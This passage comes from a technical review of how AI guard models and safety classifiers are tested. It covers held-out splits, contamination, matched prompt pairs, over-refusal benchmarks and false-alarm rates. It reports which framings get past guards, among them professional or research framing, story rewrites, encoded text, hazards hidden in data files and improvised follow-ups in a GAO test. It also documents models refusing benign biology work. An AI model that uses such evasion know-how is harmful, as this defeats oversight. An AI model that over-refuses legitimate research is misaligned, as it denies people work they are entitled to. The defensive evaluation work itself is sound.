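The Enron row gives false-alarm rates. A probe trained on Enron emails flagged 0.8% of them, and a probe trained without them flagged 17.4%. The gaps vary so much that the average is a poor guide to any one dataset. AdvBench and HarmBench are both collections of plain harmful requests, but when each was left out of training, the probe caught 90.8% of AdvBench and 42.8% of HarmBench. Results also don't carry over from one guarded model to another. The Llama probe caught 98.9% of the injections in the InjecAgent dataset, while the probe on the smallest Qwen model caught none.

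Mosscap is the part of the study closest to hidden instructions. Its prompts try to extract a secret password from a system prompt. The probe missed 0.5% of them when it had trained on Mosscap prompts and about 21% when it hadn't. Every Mosscap conversation has the same system prompt and none is harmless, so a probe trained on Mosscap could score almost perfectly just by recognising that system prompt. PromptGuard 2, a small classifier from Meta, scored 100% on the same attempts, but this result is also hard to interpret because PromptGuard read the system prompt together with the user's message and might have been reacting to either. Testing it on harmless questions under the same system prompt would show which one it was reacting to.

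### What the probe had learned, and the fixes that failed

To look for shortcuts, Fomin trained a second set of probes on features from a sparse autoencoder. This is a tool that rewrites a model's activations as a very long list of features, only a few of them active at a time, each of which ideally stands for one concept. If wⱼ is the weight that the full classifier gives feature j, and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight after retraining without dataset i, then the feature's retention is

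rⱼ = minᵢ (wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ).

A retention near 1 means that the feature matters about as much whichever dataset is missing. One feature's weight fell to 3% of its original value when Fomin removed the Jayavibhav dataset, so nearly all its apparent usefulness came from that dataset. He counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. On Llama, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features (28%) were shortcuts, and on Gemma 44% were. The Llama figure depends heavily on the cut-off, falling to 14% at 0.3 and rising to 56% at 0.7.

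Fomin also trained a classifier to identify which of the 18 datasets a prompt came from. It was right 96.6% of the time, against 5.6% by chance. This shows that a shortcut based on the source was available, but not that the probe used it. Deleting the 14 shortcut features moved the AUC by only 0.1 points because other features made up for them, and he does not claim that shortcuts cause the gap.

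He then tried seven standard remedies, which changed accuracy on left-out datasets by between −1.75 and +0.7 points:

| Remedy | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| Deleting shortcut features (on Gemma) | +0.7 |
| Training that penalises information about the source | +0.4 |
| Balancing harmful and harmless examples | 0.0 |
| Giving small datasets more weight (two versions) | −0.5 and −1.0 |
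| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Removing the 16 directions that best identify the source | −1.75 |

These are changes in accuracy, so they can't be subtracted directly from an 8.4-point gap in AUC, but they are much smaller than the 17 to 25 points that several datasets lost. The last remedy raised accuracy on one dataset by 21 points and lowered it on another by 34. Removing 16 random directions from the activations made almost no difference (−0.02 points), so the directions that identify the source must also carry information about harm. This is to be expected, because a collection of weapons questions is recognisable partly by its subject.

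All seven remedies rework the same prompts without adding any new kinds. Fomin also did limited tuning, so more tuning may improve one of them.

### Attack families, topics, languages and dates

Leaving out one dataset is too easy a test if a similar one stays in the training data. When Fomin left out AdvBench and HarmBench one at a time, the probe's accuracy on the two together was 71.1%, but it was 44.6% when he left out both at once. For jailbreaks and for injections, leaving out the whole category lowered accuracy by only about a point more than leaving out its datasets one at a time. To hold out an attack family properly, a tester has to find its members in every source, including any that a model produced while paraphrasing other prompts.

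A held-out family can also be no harder to detect than the rest. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports tests of a classifier called AdvGuard on four families of attack that try to extract a system prompt. With each family left out of training in turn, AdvGuard caught 99.98% of the unseen attacks on average and raised no false alarms. Perhaps these attacks resemble each other because they all have the same goal. But the researchers split their harmless prompts at random, so the harmless prompts in the test resembled those in training, and a classifier that had learned what those prompts look like could flag everything else. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, has a better design, in which the researchers held out each attack family together with the harmless sessions from the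 same machines.

Holding out a topic, such as everything about radiological weapons, shows whether what a classifier learned from chemical and biological questions carries over to it. A failure here is less alarming than a failure on the other held-out tests, because the developer can see from the policy which topics need examples and can write them. The test is more useful as a warning about topics that a future version of the policy might add.

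The effect of language is harder to isolate. The probe in *When Benchmarks Lie* caught only 55.8% of a left-out multilingual jailbreak set, but that set differs from the others in more than language. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) included harmful requests in Zulu among twelve families of attack. One detector it tested, MTK, compares a prompt's activations with those of 1,600 reference prompts. With its threshold set to flag about 5% of real users' harmless prompts, MTK caught 75% of the Zulu requests when guarding Llama 3 but 3% when guarding Llama 2. Its AUC was at least 0.90 for both models. A cleaner test would translate the same harmful and harmless prompts into each language. Without the harmless prompts, a classifier that flagged everything in Zulu would score 100%.

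Finally, a tester can train on everything before a certain date and test on everything after it. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) did this with 3,900 jailbreak attempts and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month missed 0.2% of attempts at first and 5.5% nine months later. The rise probably understates how much harder new methods are to detect, because the researchers drew many of the attempts from archived pages of a jailbreak-sharing website in proportion to users' votes, so a popular old jailbreak could keep appearing for months. A split by date comes closest to what an operator will face, but topics, users and attacks all change together, so it can't show which change caused the misses.

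### Labels, duplicates and thresholds

Datasets follow different labelling policies, so a tester should relabel all the examples under one policy before splitting them. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes one way to do this. Several language models checked the labels of 32,460 examples from nine safety datasets against a common list of 15 categories, and people decided the disputed cases.

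Testers also need to keep copies of the same prompt from landing in both the training and test data. Checking for exact copies, as Majhi and colleagues did, misses a jailbreak template that appears fifty times with a different question at the end. A tester can find such near-copies by comparing overlapping runs of words, or by comparing embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), and then put each group entirely on one side of the split. In Fomin's collection, 10.5% of the prompts were exact duplicates across datasets, all of them harmless. Some left-out harmless prompts therefore still had copies in the training data, and removing those copies would probably have widened the gap he found.

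Near-copies within the test set cause a different problem by making it look larger than it is. Tehabsim and colleagues found that the prompts in one published attack set all contained the same request and differed mainly in the string of characters added at the end. Testing a detector on 500 such prompts is a poor measure of how it handles 500 different requests. The researchers built a replacement set with 850 distinct requests.

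The threshold also needs to be chosen on data outside the test set. Otherwise, the result describes a threshold that nobody could have known in advance. This can considerably overstate a classifier's performance, since the best threshold for a left-out dataset ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 in *When Benchmarks Lie*. In *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources*, Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) built an alarm that monitors a stream of attacks for signs of a new method, and set its threshold using only known methods. Two versions of the alarm detected 46% and 65% of the unseen methods.

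The harmless prompts used to set a threshold should come from real users if possible. When Tehabsim and colleagues set MTK's threshold to flag 5% of Dolly, a collection of tidy written instructions, MTK flagged 12–27% of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the guarded model. Setting the threshold on other prompts from real users reduced this to 3–5%, but it also lowered the average share of attacks caught on Llama 2 from 97% to 57%. The 97% figure had depended on a false-alarm rate well above the stated 5% limit.

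The same caution applies to every other setting. MTK's published version fixes a random seed, a number that determines, among other things, which reference prompts the method uses. Of the roughly 50 seeds the researchers tried, the published one ranked first by average AUC on three guarded models and second on the fourth. They don't speculate about the reason, but regardless, anyone who reruns the method with another seed should expect a lower score.

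### Public benchmarks and contamination

Holding out a dataset only works if the tester controls the training data. A company that downloads a finished guard model often doesn't know what it trained on, which may have included public test prompts. This problem, called contamination, lets a classifier score well from memory. A milder version occurs when a model trains on the official training half of a benchmark and is tested on the other half. The benefit can be narrow. *UniGuard* (2026) reports that adding the training policies of one benchmark, PolicyGuardBench, raised a small guard model's score on that benchmark from 64.8 to 70.3 but brought only minor gains on two others.

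Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guard models on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones written for the study. Every model in the comparison was less accurate on the new prompts than on the public ones, and the model with the best score on the public prompts had the largest drop.

| Guard model | Public prompts | New prompts | Gap (points) |
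|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 9.9 |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 |

Young suggests contamination as a possible explanation but concedes that the study can't prove it. There are several others.

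The two sets have different proportions of harmful and harmless prompts. About 500 of the 1,300 public prompts are harmless, but only 10 of the 145 new ones are. A model that let everything through would score 38% on the first set and 7% on the second, even if it had memorised nothing. Young's totals are detailed enough to correct for this. LlamaGuard-3-8B caught about 22% of the harmful public prompts and between 19% and 27% of the harmful new ones, so the difference in proportions explains almost all of its 26-point gap. The correction changes little for Qwen3Guard, which caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones.

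Sampling error can't explain a gap that size, because Young puts the margin of error for the new prompts at about 8 points either way. But the 145 prompts come from one study and cover only a few styles of request, and another author's prompts might give quite different results.

The new prompts were also different, and perhaps harder. Many present the request as corporate security work or academic research. Across all the models, 87% of the requests with a corporate framing and 74% of those with a research framing got through, compared with 8% to 24%, depending on the category, of the plain requests in JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. Of the jailbreaks that Young took from a public collection of real attempts, 46% also got through, which suggests that publication isn't what made the JailbreakBench prompts easy to block.

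Some of the labels are debatable. Young expected a guard model to refuse a new prompt in which a customer asks for a late refund because of a death in the family, and another that asks which household chemicals should never be mixed. A shop's chatbot might have a rule about late refunds, but few safety policies would prohibit either request. Two annotators agreed closely on the labels, which shows that they applied the same standard, but the guard models may not have been built to apply it.

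The drop for Qwen3Guard is real, but it combines the effects of any contamination with those of changes in style, difficulty and policy. A tester could separate these effects by writing new prompts on the same topics and in the same style as the public ones. If the score falls on those too, memorisation is a likely cause. If it falls only on requests with a professional framing, the classifier has trouble recognising such requests, and more training examples might help.

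Young recommends judging guard models by how little their performance drops on new prompts, and Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B does best by that standard. This is bad advice if taken alone, because a model that guessed at random would show no drop. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B caught about half of the harmful prompts in both sets and wrongly flagged 34% of the harmless ones.

### How current guard models compare

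The 2026 comparison by Harsh and colleagues is much larger, with 79,331 prompts. Six of its 14 guard models are shown below. The false positive rates are calculated from the paper's precision and recall figures.

| Guard model | Size (parameters) | Harmful caught | Harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Guard | 4 billion | 84% | 46% |
| Nemotron Safety | 8 billion | 77% | 31% |
| WildGuard | 7 billion | 74% | 33% |
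| Granite Guardian | 8 billion | 69% | 25% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 33% | 11% |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 20 billion | 25% | 7% |

Qwen Guard ranks first, as it did on Young's public prompts, but it would have ranked tenth if the researchers had not counted its "controversial" label as unsafe. Size made no clear difference across the 14 models.

GPT-OSS Safeguard, which OpenAI built to apply whatever policy the developer supplies, caught only 25% of harmful prompts but flagged the fewest harmless ones. Some of its misses may be disagreements with the labels. Nearly three quarters of the harmful prompts come from the same automatically scored collection as the harmless ones, so the benchmark largely measures agreement with a toxicity scorer and is weak evidence of how well classifiers handle questions on weapons or private data.

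Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* covers newer releases, such as NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety and IBM's Granite Guardian 4.1. The firm partnered with NVIDIA, whose models are among those compared, but says it did the analysis independently. The benchmark averages F1 over WildGuardMix's test set, ToxicChat and XSTest. All three date from 2023 or 2024, so any of the newer models could have trained on them. WildGuard certainly trained on the other part of WildGuardMix, which gives it the advantage of a random split on a third of its score.

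Rankings like these can help a company draw up a shortlist, but they don't show which model will do best on its own traffic. An expensive model may also not be worth the money. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, an earlier comparison of 18 defences, found that simple baselines often did about as well on unfamiliar attacks as far more elaborate methods.

### A worked split with six sources

Suppose a company is building a classifier to detect both weapons questions and attempts to obtain private data. The company has six sources of prompts. The numbers in this example are invented.

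| Source | Harmful | Harmless | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Questions written by staff | 1,000 | 1,000 | Left out in turn |
| B. Public list of direct requests | 800 | 0 | Left out in turn |
| C. Public jailbreak collection | 1,500 | 0 | Left out in turn |
| D. Prompts written by a model | 2,000 | 2,000 | Left out in turn |
| E. User traffic, January to June | 200 | 12,000 | January to April left out in turn, May for the threshold, June sealed |
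| F. Prompts from an outside firm | 300 | 300 | Sealed |

The team relabels everything under its current policy, then groups near-duplicates across all six sources. The 1,500 jailbreaks in C turn out to be variations on 300 templates, and some of D's prompts are paraphrases of B's. The team keeps only one copy of anything that appears in two sources. It sets aside F and the June traffic, and nobody looks at them until the end.

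Next the team trains five classifiers, each without one of the sources A to E. For the first four, it sets the threshold to flag 1% of May's 2,000 harmless prompts, or 20 prompts. A limit of 0.1% would depend on only two prompts, so the team would need far more traffic to set one reliably. For the classifier trained without E, the team can't use May's traffic to set the threshold either, so it uses harmless prompts from A and D that it kept out of training. For comparison, the team also trains one classifier on a random split.

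| Source left out | Measure | Random split | Source left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Harmful caught | 97% | 84% |
| B | Harmful caught | 99% | 96% |
| C | Harmful caught | 98% | 51% |
| D | Harmful caught | 99% | 90% |
| E | Harmless flagged | 1% | 7% |

The 96% for B is not very reassuring, because A and D also contain plenty of direct requests. The classifier is weak on C. To find out why, the team sorts the jailbreaks by family and holds out one family at a time, removing it from both C and D. The classifier still catches 80% of role-play requests when that family is held out, but only 18% of requests in encoded text when that one is. The team now knows to collect encoded requests, along with harmless encoded text. The result for E shows what would have happened if the team had set the threshold without any real traffic.

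After adding the new examples, the team trains the final classifier on A to D and the traffic from January to April, sets the threshold on May, and opens the sealed data. The team checks the false positive rate on June's harmless prompts, but June's 30 or so harmful prompts are too few to estimate the miss rate well, so the team uses F for that. The classifier catches 240 of F's 300 harmful prompts, or 80%. If the prompts are independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 75% to 84%. If the outside firm instead wrote five versions of each of only 60 ideas, and the classifier treats all five alike, the interval is roughly 70% to 90%.

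If the team decides that 80% isn't enough and studies the 60 misses to improve the classifier, F becomes development data, and the next version must be tested on a new sealed source.

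## Testing indirect and dual-use requests and counting false alarms

A held-out dataset can show that a classifier misses requests, but it rarely shows why, because topic, style and labelling policy all change together. Testers can narrow down the cause with matched pairs of requests that differ in only one respect. The classifier's verdict should change if the two requests differ in harm, but not if they differ only in wording.

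### Building and scoring matched pairs

To vary the harm, a tester replaces the detail that makes a request dangerous and leaves the rest alone. For example, Knight, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *FORTRESS*, pair a request for a nerve agent protocol, which uses the agent's systematic chemical name, with the same request for aspirin. Suppose a classifier judges 100 pairs like this, with these invented results:

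| | Harmless twin passed | Harmless twin flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request flagged | 50 | 30 |
| Harmful request missed | 15 | 5 |

The classifier catches 80% of the harmful requests and flags 35% of the harmless ones. It gets 50 pairs right and 5 exactly backwards, a difference of 45 in 100. That is also the difference between 80% and 35%, because pairs with both requests flagged count towards both rates and cancel out. Statisticians call this number Youden's J:

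J = true positive rate − false positive rate.

A classifier that flags everything or nothing has a J of 0. If the classifier gives scores, a tester can also count the pairs in which the harmful request scores higher, which doesn't require a threshold.

To vary the wording, the tester rewrites each harmful request as a paraphrase, in another language or with a professional framing. The harmless twins need the same treatment. Here are some more invented results:

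| Version | Harmful caught | Harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 96% | 2% |
| Paraphrase | 91% | 2% |
| Professional framing | 58% | 1% |
| Another language | 88% | 31% |

As the last column shows, the classifier flags nearly a third of harmless requests in the other language, which may inflate its 88% there. Without that column, only the professional framing would look like a serious problem.

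Kramár and colleagues tested classifiers on plain cyberattack requests and on versions that Gemini 2.5 Pro had worked into stories. They used an automated check to confirm that the answers to the rewritten requests were still harmful. A prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash and the probe they selected for further study each missed 8.6% of the plain requests, but Flash missed 20.7% of the rewritten ones and the probe missed 42.5%.

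The study also tested the probe on harmful requests placed in known jailbreak templates. It missed only 2.4% of these, a smaller share than for plain requests. The templates themselves may have triggered the probe. Testing harmless requests in the same templates would have shown whether they did, but none of the study's harmless sets includes any.

### Matched biology prompts

For *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 sets of three protein-design prompts that share a task but have different target proteins. The benign version uses a human protein, the borderline version uses one from a dangerous pathogen such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and the dual-use version uses a toxin or a protein from a tightly controlled pathogen. They sent each prompt five times to 19 models in May 2026. The table shows refusal rates for six of the models, with J calculated from the benign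 and dual-use prompts.

| Model | Benign refused | Dual-use refused | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 100% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 0.04 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 0.01 |

Kimi refuses the most and DeepSeek almost the least, yet they are about equally bad at telling benign prompts from the rest. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 refused every prompt that Opus 4.6 had refused, plus 23 more of the 141, and 21 of the additional refusals were of benign prompts. The change couldn't have improved the dual-use figure, which was already 100%. These results predate Anthropic's August rewrite of its biology policy.

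Weidener and colleagues found that 99.8% of refusals by Anthropic's models had the same stated reason, which suggests that they came from a filter with a few fixed messages rather than from the model's own reasoning. Refusal rates also varied widely by task. Anthropic's models refused 10% of benign prompts about predicting a protein's structure and 84% of those about designing enzymes, although all the prompts concerned ordinary human proteins.

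The ranking depends on whether models should refuse the dual-use prompts. These prompts have a legitimate research context, and someone designing a protein that binds to a toxin may be working on an antidote. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 prompts that explicitly ask for something harmful. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 96% of those, 17% of the dual-use prompts and 4% of the benign ones. Its J is 0.13 if the dual-use prompts count as harmful and 0.92 if only the explicit ones do. Opus 4.7 scores 0.23 either way, so Gemini moves from behind it to far ahead.

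The matching isn't perfect either. In the sample set, the dual-use prompt describes its target as a toxin and a "select agent", the US government's term for a controlled pathogen or toxin. A classifier could get that pair right by reacting to that wording.

Harmless test prompts can contain a similar giveaway. People who write harmless questions on sensitive topics tend to add a justification, such as writing a thesis, and a classifier may then learn to treat justifications as a sign that a request is harmless. To prevent this, *SSP-Bench* (2026) has a language model generate harmless questions near the boundary under rules that they should mostly be 8 to 15 words long, sound like a real user's, and leave the legitimate purpose unstated.

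### Why two experts should label each request

If only one person labels the test requests, nobody can tell that person's mistakes from the classifier's. If two experts label the same requests independently under the same written policy, their disagreements give an estimate of how much of the apparent error comes from the labels. The labellers need to be experts because a layperson can't tell whether a laboratory step is routine or dangerous.

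The share of requests on which they agree is a poor measure, because two people can agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected if each expert kept the same proportion of "harmful" labels but assigned them at random. Say two experts label 100 requests and agree on 80. If each marks half of them harmful, pₑ is 0.5 and κ is 0.6, which is moderate agreement. If each marks only ten harmful and they never pick the same one, they still agree on 80, but pₑ is 0.82 and κ is −0.11. They agree slightly less than chance would predict, and the test has no usable harmful labels.

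Published agreement figures often measure something other than whether experts agree on which prompts to block. Weidener and colleagues report an average Krippendorff's alpha of 0.887, but this measures agreement among three language models on whether a response was a refusal. The prompts' risk labels came from fixed rules applied to public databases, so they are reproducible, but we can't tell from them whether two biosecurity experts would want the same prompts blocked.

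When experts disagree about a request, a third can decide, or the tester can put disputed requests in a separate borderline group and report how many the classifier flags without counting any as errors. Using a borderline group is more honest when the policy itself is unclear. Asking experts more specific questions also helps. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that refusing by topic is too crude for cybersecurity and proposes judging requests along several dimensions. Two experts who disagree about the verdict may find that they disagree on only one dimension.

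### Functional tests and over-refusal sets

A functional test is a small group of cases that checks one specific ability. HateCheck, which Paul Röttger and colleagues published in 2021, applied this idea from software testing to hate speech classifiers. It has 29 functional tests. One consists of posts that quote hate speech to condemn it, and others use altered spellings. Each test gets its own score, so a low score identifies a weakness that an overall average would hide.

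XSTest, from some of the same researchers, applied this approach to chatbots. It has 250 harmless prompts in ten categories, including words with two meanings, historical events and private details about fictional characters, along with 200 harmful prompts for contrast. Each harmless category has 25 prompts, so one prompt moves the category's score by 4 percentage points, and small differences between classifiers mean little.

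Over-refusal sets are larger but less precise. OR-Bench contains 80,000 prompts that are harmless but likely to provoke a refusal. Weidener and colleagues note that its developers tested 32 models and found that the safer ones tended to refuse more harmless prompts. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) combines OR-Bench's hard subset with two similar collections, FalseReject and PHTest, and with harmful prompts from other sources. The harmful prompts are essential because a classifier that never flags anything gets a perfect score on an over-refusal set.

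The prompts in these sets are chosen to cause false alarms, so the false positive rate on them is much higher than on ordinary traffic. The rate is useful for comparing two versions of a classifier but is a poor predictor of how many users either version will block.

Translating a pair of harmful and harmless requests may also require changing its setting. *ROK-FORTRESS* (2026) adapts such pairs to South Korea, for instance by replacing an American test site with a Korean one. A literal translation would test whether a safeguard can process Korean text, but not whether it recognises Korean targets.

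### Open classifiers on biology tasks

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) contains 61 routine tasks from published biology and 46 invented tasks that conceal a hazard. One routine task is a request for molecules that bind to a snake toxin, as in antivenom research. One invented task is a request to produce a protein described only by an attached sequence file, which turns out to encode a toxin. Fourteen experts wrote the tasks and reviewed each other's work.

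Sixteen combinations of model and agent software attempted each task three times. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on concealed hazards. Nearly every combination refused routine tasks more often than concealed hazards. Most refusals came from the provider's filter. For example, GPT-5.5's filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, and the model itself declined another 4%.

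Combinations that refused more routine tasks also refused more hazards (the correlation was 0.91). Wintermute and colleagues take this as a sign that surface wording triggers both kinds of refusal. The evidence is weak, because stricter providers would refuse more of everything whatever the trigger. The higher refusal rate on routine tasks is better evidence, but the experts chose routine tasks with alarming vocabulary and wrote the hazards to avoid it, so the result shows how the filters perform when wording is deliberately misleading. The two groups also aren't matched pairs.

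A provider's filter can combine several classifiers and probes, so these results can't be assigned to any one of them. The biology software company behind part of the study then tested six openly available guard models by themselves. LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation* describes how it pasted the data files into the prompts of 33 concealed hazards and 40 routine tasks, ran each guard three times and took the majority verdict. Its figures for four of the six are:

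| Guard model | Hazards caught | Routine tasks flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 76% | 55% |
| GPT-OSS Safeguard | 24% | 28% |
| Shieldstral, at its strictest threshold | 24% | over 50% |
| Nemotron | 9% | 12% |

Llama Guard 4 has the best J, at 0.21. With so few tasks, the margin of error is also about 0.21, so even this guard is barely distinguishable from one that flags at random. Shieldstral, a new classifier from Mistral, scored routine tasks higher on average than hazards, and its AUC was 0.41. LatchBio concludes that Shieldstral's ranking is backwards, but the 95% interval for the AUC, roughly 0.28 to 0.54, includes the 0.5 expected from random scores, so the ranking may be random.

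The guards' stated reasons reveal more than their scores. Llama Guard 4 applied its weapons category 34 times to legitimate research and 3 times to hazards. It caught most hazards under "code interpreter abuse", apparently because the prompts contained scripts or sequence files. Five of the six guards flagged a malaria-control project and a study of how a meningitis virus binds. GPT-OSS Safeguard, which writes out its reasoning, usually mentioned dual use but still judged the hazards harmless in 84% of its attempts.

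However, LatchBio's title overstates its findings. The test covers only classifiers that read prompts, and a deployed system may also check responses. Several of these guards were built for general harms, and only Llama Guard 4's categories name biological weapons explicitly. The hazards are also hidden in data, and a guard that can't recognise a toxin from its sequence lacks biological knowledge, which training on more varied phrasing would not fix. Long pasted sequences also sent WildGuard into repetitive loops in which it gave no verdict. A general conclusion about indirect wording would require a test with hazards that an expert could recognise from the words alone.

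But hiding a request's purpose doesn't always work. *ABC-Bench* (2026) includes a biology task whose wording hides its purpose, which is to evade the screening of DNA orders. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt. This is only one task, and the refusals may have come from the models, their filters or both.

### FORTRESS and what its scores leave out

FORTRESS covers weapons, political violence and crime, with 500 public prompts and a private set. Experienced human testers wrote the prompts to get past the safeguards of models from several companies, and each prompt has a harmless version. For each harmful prompt, an expert wrote four to seven yes-or-no questions about whether a response contains particular useful details. Three language models answer these questions. The risk score is the average percentage of "yes" answers, and the over-refusal score is the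 percentage of harmless versions that the model refuses.

In the original study, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a risk score of 14 and refused 22% of harmless twins, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had a risk score of 66 and refused 1.4%. OpenAI's o1 had a risk score of 22 and refused 5.2%, far fewer than Claude for a similar level of risk. Newer models have much lower risk scores than most of their predecessors. On Scale AI's current *Fortress* leaderboard, the risk scores are 13.4 for GPT-6.2 Astra, 15.6 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 18.7 for the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro.

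These scores are of little use for judging classifiers because of how the leaderboard treats blocked prompts. If a provider's filter blocks a harmful prompt, that prompt gets a risk score of zero, and if it blocks a harmless twin, the over-refusal score doesn't count the block as a refusal. A filter that blocked every prompt would therefore get a perfect score of 0 on both. Anyone using FORTRESS to test a classifier should count blocked harmless prompts as false positives.

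Among the twins, the aspirin question and many of the historical questions are also easy to tell apart from harmful requests, so a low over-refusal score doesn't show that a safeguard can handle a toxicologist's questions. Knight and colleagues left out offensive cyber operations, partly because harmful and legitimate uses are so hard to separate there.

### The US government's covert tests

In spring 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for Congress, tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok from undercover accounts. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, released in November 2026, investigators got information for a bomb attack from two of them and for an attack on the electrical grid from the other two. Getting the information took less than 12 hours in each case. GAO checked the information with experts and on location, and judged it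 feasible.

All four safeguards at some point denied a request, removed information or suspended an account, but the investigators got around them using what GAO calls common techniques. *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on the full report, adds that the investigators began with prewritten prompts from published sources, which failed on all four platforms. They succeeded only after improvising follow-up questions, so a test limited to the prewritten prompts would have found no problem.

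GAO tested whole products and saw only what a user sees, so its results don't establish that safety classifiers failed in all four. A denial could be the guarded model's own refusal or a classifier's block. The removal of information suggests a separate check, though Brinsa reports that two companies deleted parts of the chat history a day after testing and GAO couldn't tell whether this was a safeguard or an error. The dedicated classifiers that Anthropic and OpenAI describe also look for chemical, biological and cyber content, so they may not have been checking for bombs or attacks on power lines.

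GAO's results therefore show that a determined person could get past the combined safeguards on these topics in spring 2026. They don't include a miss rate for any classifier. They also don't include a false positive rate, because GAO didn't test harmless requests. Brinsa also reports that OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses and found that three fell short of its current policy. Responses that each pass review may still form a plan together, which a test of single requests can't detect.

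### How many false alarms a rare harm produces

Suppose 10 of a million exchanges are harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of those and flags 0.05% of the rest. It produces 9.5 correct flags and about 500 false ones, so about one flag in 54 is correct. Raising the catch rate to 100% would add half a correct flag, while halving the false positive rate would remove about 250 false ones. For half of all flags to be correct, the false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000.

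Whether 500 false flags are acceptable depends on what follows a flag and how the flags are distributed. An operator can send 500 exchanges in a million to a slower model, but could not justify suspending 500 accounts. If one exchange in a thousand is a harmless biology question and the classifier flags 30% of those, these questions account for 300 of the 500 false flags. The overall rate is still 0.05%, but the classifier is nearly useless to a biologist. For example, The Next Web reports that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak.

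A tester should therefore report two false positive rates, one on a random sample of traffic and one on harmless requests from the experts most likely to be affected. The traffic sample has to be large. If a classifier flags none of n harmless prompts, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its false positive rate is about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 0.05% therefore takes at least 6,000 harmless prompts with none flagged. Flagging none of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts shows only that the rate on prompts like those is below about 1.2%.

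### Comparing classifiers at the same false positive rate

In LatchBio's test, Llama Guard 4 caught 76% of hazards and GPT-OSS Safeguard caught 24%. But Llama Guard 4 also flagged twice as many routine tasks, and almost any classifier catches more hazards if it flags more prompts. The usual solution is to adjust both thresholds until the classifiers flag the same share of harmless prompts, then compare how many hazards each one catches.

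A guard that gives only a yes-or-no verdict has no threshold to adjust, but a tester can still make a rough comparison by supposing that the operator ignores a random half of Llama Guard 4's flags. The remaining flags would cover 38% of hazards and 28% of routine tasks, half the original rates. With the two guards' false positive rates equal, Llama Guard 4's lead over GPT-OSS Safeguard in hazards flagged shrinks from 52 percentage points to 14. That is about five of the 33 hazards, too few to be confident that Llama Guard 4 is better.

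The comparison should use the false positive rate the operator can afford, because the classifier that leads at 28% may trail at 0.05%.

Kramár and colleagues choose the threshold that minimises a weighted average of the error rates on their validation data, rather than fixing one rate. False positives on ordinary traffic have a weight of 50, missed attacks 5, and false positives on security questions that resemble attacks 2. So they accept far more false alarms for security professionals than for everyone else. The selected probe flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.7% of harmless security questions.

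The weights apply to rates rather than to numbers of people, so they favour ordinary users over catching attacks less than they appear to. At these weights, a 1-point drop in missed attacks offsets a 0.1-point rise in false alarms. In the example with 10 harmful exchanges in a million, that means accepting 1,000 more false alarms to catch a tenth of an attack, or 10,000 for each attack caught. Operators who use weights should calculate this ratio for their own traffic before settling on them.

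### Thresholds that fail on other traffic

A threshold that works for one kind of traffic can fail on another, as MTK's did on real users' prompts. In the most extreme example in Kramár and colleagues' study, a probe flagged 1.1% of short harmless prompts but 82% of very long harmless ones, which averaged over 900,000 tokens.

The probe raises more false alarms on long prompts because it adds together the scores of several components, each taken at the token where that component scores highest. A longer prompt has more tokens that could score high by chance. If a short prompt counts as one chance with a 1.1% probability of a false alarm, the probability of at least one false alarm reaches 82% after about 150 independent chances. False alarms can build up over a long conversation in a similar way.

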